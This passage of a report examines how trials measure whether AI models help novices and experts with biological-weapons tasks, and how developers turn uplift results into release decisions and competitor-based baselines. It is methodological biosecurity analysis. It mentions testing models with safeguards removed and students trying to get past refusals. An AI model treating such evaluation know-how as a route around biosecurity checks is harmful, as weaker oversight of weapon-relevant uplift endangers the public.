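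Adkins and Koopman also disagree about whether to judge a fleet by its overall record or by its individual crashes. Adkins wants regulators to rely on data from millions of miles and not to overreact to a "single viral video". In a comment on his blog, Koopman predicts that people will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because society will demand it. Suppose a fleet has 20 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, and a careful driver would have avoided 5 of the 20. The fleet has prevented 80 crashes, which is a good reason to keep it running, but the 5 avoidable crashes are still a good reason to require the company to change how its cars drive.

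## Independent trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

A chatbot that knows virology can contribute to a biological attack only through a person who uses it. Researchers who study this kind of misuse therefore measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use AI and the internet. The control group, which serves as the baseline, can use only the internet. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in talent, motivation and experience, so the control group's results show roughly what the AI group would have achieved without AI. This removes most of the need for the adjustments that crash researchers make to their human benchmarks.

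A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that an AI system solves by itself. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting experimental data. The score measures what the AI can do, but not whether a novice would ask it the right question, notice its mistakes or be able to follow its advice. A model can score below experts and still provide uplift. If experts answer 60% of some questions correctly, a model 40%, and a novice with a search engine 5%, the novice would gain a lot by copying the model's answers. A model that scores above experts provides no uplift if novices can easily find the same answers online.

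By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered, because much laboratory skill comes from practice.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 to test whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help novices with biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

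Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

Several features of the design made the comparison fair:

- The researchers registered the main outcome publicly before the trial began, so they couldn't choose a more striking one afterwards.
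- The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.
- Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.
- The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic without the companies' safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.
- The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group admitted to occasional use, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

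Neither group could email anyone or post questions on a forum. The baseline is therefore a novice working alone, and someone with a friend in a biology department might do better even without AI.

The main outcome was completing all three "core" tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

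The individual tasks look better for AI:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells is close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the other group, which is a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

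Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. A few able people can put their group ahead at many steps, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. This makes such a result more likely to arise by chance than if the steps were independent coin tosses, which would favour AI this strongly about once in 180,000 trials. When the researchers analysed how far each participant got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

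### How "no significant uplift" and "probably some uplift" can both be true

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. If two more people in the AI group had done so, its success rate would have been 7.8%, above the control group's. The nine were probably unusually capable. If success on each task were independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the control group would have completed all three, but 5% and 7% did, so the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. With so few of these people, the result depends heavily on which group each one happened to be in.

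To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%, but researchers usually want something closer to 95% before they call an effect significant. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

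The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. AI seemed to help with most of the separate tasks, so the model attributes the reversal in the main outcome mostly to chance. This is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks to a similar extent, but less so if AI is good at explaining how to grow cells and bad at choosing pieces of DNA.

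The trial was also too small for the success rates it produced. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the control group did. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 12% with AI. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

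A significance test starts by assuming that AI has no effect. That assumption puts the burden of proof on a drug company trying to show that its drug works, but it favours a developer trying to show that its model is harmless, because a small trial is more likely to miss a real effect. The developer should show how large an uplift the evidence rules out. For the core tasks, the top of the model's interval is a ratio of 2.35, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 15%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a tripling of success, but it can't exclude a doubling.

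The trial provides much less evidence about absolute risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Even the nine who completed all three core tasks might have failed outside the trial.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The effect may be small because text can't teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

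*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, gives another explanation. The researchers examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 60 succeeded.

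Those twelve are 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly, but 41% of the 29 who had a chance of succeeding. Wrong advice therefore accounts for more of the failures than it first appeared, and lack of manual skill for fewer. The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who noticed the bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, the trial's result may understate the uplift from current AI.

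### The same generation of models on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Their 57 novices answered biology questions and wrote code, but did no laboratory work.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
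| Novices | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 from mostly non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds |
| Assignment | Each person in one group | The 10 alternated between having AI and not; the 47 had one condition each |
| Work | Five physical tasks | Eight sets of questions and coding tasks |
| Time allowed | 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Main AI models | o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, with GPT-5 added later | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, with Claude Opus 4 added later |
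| Success with AI | 5.2% | About 17% |
| Success with internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |

The models were nearly the same, so they can't explain why the results differ so much. Safety filters don't explain it either, because about 90% of the novices in the computer study gave no sign of having trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are successes divided by failures. The ratio of success rates is about 3.4, which is comparable to the laboratory trial's 1.42 because both are ratios of success rates. The choice of measure matters more when success is common. In the laboratory task of growing cells, AI's advantage is 1.25 as a ratio of rates and about 1.8 as a ratio of odds.

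Novices with AI showed no uplift on one set of tasks, a long virology problem. They scored 0.53 and those without AI scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the novices were given the published paper that described the relevant method, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the advantage of having AI to search the literature. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. But if this explanation is right, the uplift on other tasks depended partly on how hard it was for the control group to find the right source, and a better-prepared control group would have made the same AI look less dangerous.

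The baseline also depends on how hard the control group tries. Most participants who answered the written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question. If people without AI gave up sooner, the baseline was too low. The laboratory trial, by contrast, offered a bonus for completing the work.

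### Novices against experts, and against the AI alone

Experts are a harder baseline, but novices with AI outscored them on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The novices scored 0.28 on a virology test, compared with 0.22 for experts, and 0.41 on a test about human pathogens, compared with 0.31. Experts scored higher on general molecular biology, 0.33 to 0.25.

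The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had AI and up to an hour and a half. The result shows that novices can outscore experts under these conditions, but not that AI closes the gap between them when both can use it.

The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.49, nearly twice the score of novices who had AI. Many novices apparently rejected good answers or asked poor questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, novices with AI did better, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.21 for the best model alone. However, a few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have raised the novices' scores.

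The model's own score is a useful second baseline for misuse on a computer, because a user who learns to copy its answers could do better than the trial's novices even if the model doesn't improve. The score is less useful as a baseline for laboratory work, which somebody still has to carry out.

### Two smaller studies

The first studies were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, 36 people played the attackers, working in 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower on average than the internet-only baseline, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to help.

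Each team produced one plan, so the study had 12 results to compare rather than 36. With about four teams per condition, a standard two-sided rank test gives a significant result only if every team with a given model beats every team without AI. The study was therefore weak evidence of safety, even for the models it tested.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a hands-on pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure to make a harmless product. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

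| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Final product confirmed by a test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The AI group did better on every outcome, but the ratio between the groups varies widely by outcome. With five people per group, only a gap of at least four people would have been statistically significant at the usual level. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's results more, since more of its members failed the first time.

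Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task is one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because otherwise AI has little room to help. For example, if 80% of people succeed with the internet alone, AI can't multiply their success by more than 1.25. In the later trial, though, the core tasks were so hard that both groups had only a handful of successes, which made even a doubling difficult to detect. A task that about a fifth of the control group can complete would leave room for improvement and still produce enough successes to compare.

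### What changes with the baseline

The next table applies three baselines to the two larger studies. Only the first row is a comparison that the researchers made in both.

| Baseline | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | No significant uplift, and probably a modest one | Large uplift |
| Experts | No expert group, but trained scientists would presumably do much better | Novices with AI ahead on three of four tests |
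| Novices with no help at all | No such group, but probably a large improvement | No such group, but probably a large improvement |

The third baseline, a novice with neither the internet nor AI, makes AI look most powerful. In the laboratory trial, such a novice would have had equipment and a list of supplies but would not have known how to use them, so the success rate on the core tasks would probably have been close to zero. Novices with AI achieved 5.2%, which is a large improvement on that, but those with only the internet achieved 6.6%, so a comparison with the third baseline shows almost nothing about the effect of AI.

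On some of the computer tests, novices had to judge each of 4 to 10 statements true or false and get them all right. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Internet-only novices got about 5% of the virology questions right, so on the shorter questions they may have done little better than guessing. On these tests, AI accounts for most of the success of the novices who used it.

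The internet-only baseline is the right one for deciding whether to release a model, provided the internet without AI is still the realistic alternative. The expert baseline is more useful to a government that wants to know how many people could do something dangerous, whatever help they used. The two baselines can lead to different conclusions, because if novices reached expert level with the internet alone, AI would provide no uplift but the danger would still be serious.

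### Forecasts and newer models

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known.

| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast, internet only |
|---|---|---|
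| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. They overestimated the baseline even more than the effect of AI. Anyone who used their forecast of 40% success with AI to estimate the danger would have blamed AI for successes that the virologists mostly expected to happen without it.

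Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would thus roughly double the original risk estimate. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who are already skilled.

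The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters gave these figures before Rodriguez and colleagues found how many failures began with bad advice, and they might give higher ones now.

Some recent evidence concerns users other than novices. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered by Hall in Scientific American (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*), found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the size of the effect may depend on how much the user already knows. A trained biologist is better able than a novice to spot a wrong answer, so a small uplift for undergraduates doesn't imply a small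 one for experts.

Trials also take much longer than AI companies spend testing a model before release. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, notes in his article for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks to check individual models in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He says adding another model to an existing trial is cheap, and he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. His plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

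## From uplift result to safety verdict: developers' trials and eroding control groups

An AI developer usually decides whether to release a model within weeks of finishing it, too soon to run an eight-week laboratory trial. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore run shorter trials in which people answer questions or write plans. Developers still need a rule for how much uplift is too much, and a control group that represents what people would do without the model.

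### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial involving 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Researchers randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to do five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which ones involved GPT-4.

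| Measure | Experts' average gain with GPT-4 | Students' average gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" because none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, to guard against chance findings when researchers run many of them. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, so correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the threshold to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

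Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that the correction was a mistake because the study had one obvious question from the start, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. His objection is strong, since OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm, and the correction makes a miss more likely. Naming a single main outcome in advance, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial, would have settled which test counted.

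Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He describes this as a fourfold increase, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time. He also points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen once in 32 tries with coin tosses. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent.

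### Anthropic's limits for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic set numerical limits for a trial described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests published at its release. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

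| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable, while a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the limit to rule out serious uplift, and it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution but released Sonnet 4 without them.

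The control group averaged 25%, so no model could have reached the upper limits. Even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high and 75 points higher. A model can reach both limits only if the control group scores 20% or less. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.86, above the lower limit. In a group of nine, one person scoring 27 points lower would be enough to make that difference.

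Anthropic could act on an unclear result because it already had the safeguards. In his article for METR on the lessons of the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because they take months to build. He also wants companies to decide beforehand which results would require them. Using safeguards early gives developers time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that a model refuses.

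Few companies had such a result to act on. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind.

### Ratios and absolute gains

A limit on the ratio can give a different verdict from a limit on the absolute gain, for example when AI helps people with one task they rarely complete without it and another they often complete unaided.

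| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 20 |
| Easier | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 200 |

A limit of 2.8 on the ratio would flag the first model but pass the second, even though the second adds ten times as many successes. If the two tasks are equally harmful and the same number of people attempt each, the second model is more dangerous.

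When a trial leaves out part of the work, the ratio is more likely than the number of extra successes to hold outside the trial, provided that AI doesn't also help with the missing part. Suppose that nine out of ten people who complete either task would fail at a later step, with or without AI. The extra successes would fall to 2 and 20 per 1,000 attempts, but the ratios would still be 3.0 and 1.5.

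Anthropic's ratios need more caution because they compare grading scores rather than chances of success. A plan that scores 63% but contains a fatal mistake will fail, just like one that scores 25%.

### Setting a margin before the trial

A developer that finds no statistically significant difference between two groups hasn't shown that they perform equally well. Small trials often miss real effects, so running a tiny trial is the easiest way to get a reassuring result.

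An equivalence margin removes this incentive. Before the trial, the developer states the largest uplift it would accept. Afterwards, it may call the uplift acceptable only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. Drug companies use a similar method to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The table applies two possible margins to three invented trials, with approximate 95% intervals.

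| People per group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Interval for the gain, in points | Significant uplift? | Below a 10-point margin? | Below a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10% | −19 to +19 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | −8 to +8 | No | Yes | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 10% | 13% | +0.2 to +5.8 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

The largest trial gives the best evidence that the uplift is small, but a significance test makes it look the most worrying. Only the two larger trials support a safety claim with a margin of 10 points, and none of the three does with a margin of 5. Even if both groups again had a success rate of 10%, a trial would need about 280 people per group to meet the 5-point margin.

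The margin has to come from a judgement about harm, which statistics can't supply. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it wasn't clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous. A developer that chooses the margin after seeing the data can pick one that its model passes.

Anthropic's limit of 2.8 resembles a margin, but Anthropic compared it with the measured ratio rather than with the confidence interval around that ratio. The card gives a spread of ±13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups and ±11 for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations between participants, with nine people per group, the 95% interval is roughly 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4 and 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. A rule requiring the whole interval to fall below 2.8 would then have cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, as Anthropic did. If the spreads are already 95% intervals, the range for Sonnet 4 reaches about 3, and the rule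 would have cleared neither model.

### What Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare with

By June 2026, Anthropic was using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic can't say with confidence whether its strongest models cross CB-1, so it treats them as if they do and applies the safeguards. The remaining question is whether these models cross CB-2, which uses a world-leading specialist as the baseline instead of an internet search.

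Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls the uplift "significant". With groups this small, a standard two-sided rank test gives a significant result only if the chemist with the model did better than the one without in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings. In a separate biology trial, five teams of three rated their own uplift, mostly as moderate to high.

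Anthropic considered another exercise its strongest single piece of evidence about CB-2. Pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with general biologists outscored all three pairs with plant-disease specialists. Every pair had the model, so the exercise compared generalists with specialists but had no control group working without AI. To estimate the model's effect, Anthropic relied on the graders, who estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

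Such estimates are a weak substitute for a control group. Virologists, for example, greatly overestimated how well the internet-only group would do in the Active Site trial. Estimates for different tasks also can't show a trend. In November, graders estimated that work done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it. The June average for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but the teams had different tasks.

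In September, Anthropic asked experts to rate the uplift from Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. Each rater had to imagine what a web search would have provided, so some of the disagreement may come from raters imagining different baselines.

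In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the November model doesn't cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. He quotes the system card's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. He doubts that the method would warn in advance of a truly dangerous model. The limits for Opus 4 had faults, but outsiders could check its result against them.

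Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier and rely on the results for stronger models. This saves effort, but Anthropic had acknowledged in the Opus 4 card that gradual changes can hide when an important threshold is crossed.

Evidence from actual misuse has no control group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Investigators can study what an attacker did with Claude, but they have to infer what the attacker would have done without it.

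### Does "internet only" still describe anyone?

In 2024, OpenAI told its control participants that it would disqualify them for using any generative AI, including AI answers in search engines. A supervisor also watched the experts' screens. Search engines now routinely answer questions with AI, so researchers have to block part of the ordinary internet to create an "internet-only" group.

If some participants in the control group use AI anyway, the model looks safer than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it. If 30% of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as everyone else, the control group's success rate rises to 13%. The measured ratio between the two groups' success rates falls from 2 to about 1.5.

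Dependence on AI could instead exaggerate the uplift, because people who are used to AI may do worse when researchers take it away than people who never had it. About half of the students in OpenAI's study already used language models every day. OpenAI found that earlier use had no effect on accuracy, but its groups were small, and participants in a trial today may have relied on AI for years.

Experience also changes what the AI group can achieve. Partway through its 2024 study, RAND added a team that knew language models well. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams, although its members were also good at interpreting academic papers. Righetti warns that trials may underestimate what a model can do because participants are slow to learn how to use it, and because other developers may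 need months to build tools around it. A trial result can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same.

Allowing both groups to use email and forums would make the trial more realistic, but people in the control group may then receive answers that someone else got from a chatbot. Whether researchers should try to prevent this depends on the decision they want to inform. To measure what AI as a whole has added, they need a control group without it, even if few people still work that way. A company deciding whether to release another model needs to know what people can already do with existing tools. If 5% of novices succeed without any AI, 12% with existing tools and 14% with the new model, the uplift is 9 points over no AI and 2 points over existing tools.

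### Novices or experts first?

Some biosecurity writers argue that developers should worry less about novices and more about people who already have some training. Trained people can make better use of a model's answers, so they should benefit from an improving model earlier than novices do. A company that waits for uplift in novices could therefore react too late. Some past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

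Experts in OpenAI's study gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, which seems to support this view. But the difference may come from the model as well as the participants. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, in a country with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists. That makes 100 potential attackers among the novices and 0.1 among the biologists. If AI raises a novice's chance of success by 1 in 100,000, it adds 0.001 expected attacks. To add as many among biologists, it would have to raise their chance by 1 percentage point, a thousand times as much. A difference that large is quite possible if novices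 lack the laboratory skills to use good advice, so the larger number of novices doesn't establish which group adds more risk. It also doesn't affect the argument that uplift in experts would be an earlier warning.

How much those skills matter is in dispute. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments place too much weight on "tacit knowledge", practical skill that is hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. He was also making an explosive rather than a virus.

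A small Anthropic trial also raised doubts about tacit knowledge. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people tried basic laboratory tasks in 2024, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Claude looked harmless compared with the internet, while the participants' absolute performance was a reason to worry. The Active Site trial, which was much larger and used harder tasks, found much lower success rates in both groups.

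Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although he expects these trials to be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is new research, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so two small groups could be unequal by chance. One remedy is a crossover trial, in which each expert serves as their own baseline by doing one task with AI and a similar one without it. Half start with AI. But the tasks have to be equally hard, and an expert who starts with AI may learn something that helps with the second task.

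Anthropic has become less confident about how much its models help experts. In June 2026, it considered Claude Sonnet 5's uplift limited for people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts. According to a September Anthropic report quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, safeguards on earlier models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Newer models restrict a wide range of biological research questions that could serve good or harmful purposes.

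### Describing the people in the baseline

Readers can't judge a comparison with humans unless they know who the humans were and how they worked. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) is one guide to reporting these details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists it with other reporting guidance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to report how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences from the AI test. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025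 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

Even a well-described baseline can stop being useful. Anthropic still compares its models with experts' average score of 22.1% on a virology test, though it called the test saturated in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat that score. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Now that models exceed the experts' score, it can no longer help distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one.

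Reporting is poor outside biology too. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of how well AI models understand images. Forty-nine included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether those people were rushed, as the experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues may have been.

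## Marginal risk: when AI models already released become the baseline

A developer measuring how much risk its new model adds has to decide whether to compare it with a world that already contains other companies' AI. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a *pre-AI baseline* as a world without modern AI models, often one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

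In the earlier hypothetical example, a new model gave novices 9 points of uplift over a pre-AI baseline but only 2 points over a post-AI baseline. If a rival developer then releases a model that raises the success rate from 14% to 16%, that developer can also report 2 points of uplift, even though the new rate is 11 points above the 5% achieved without AI.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they specify baselines inconsistently. If a developer says its model adds no significant risk, readers may not know whether AI has made harmful tasks only slightly easier or whether earlier models had already made them much easier.

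### Competitors' models in company policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models, some only by implication.

| Developer and date of policy | Baseline | Use of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its own required safeguards |
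| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Could adjust its own safeguards, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | May adjust the recommended level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without "this particular model" | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without it |
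| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Considers the extra capability when classifying a model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Sets thresholds by the "uplift" beyond these |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Amazon's wording leaves the baseline vague, because "existing tools" might or might not include other AI models.

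These clauses are fairly new. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no clause about competitors.

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if:

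- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

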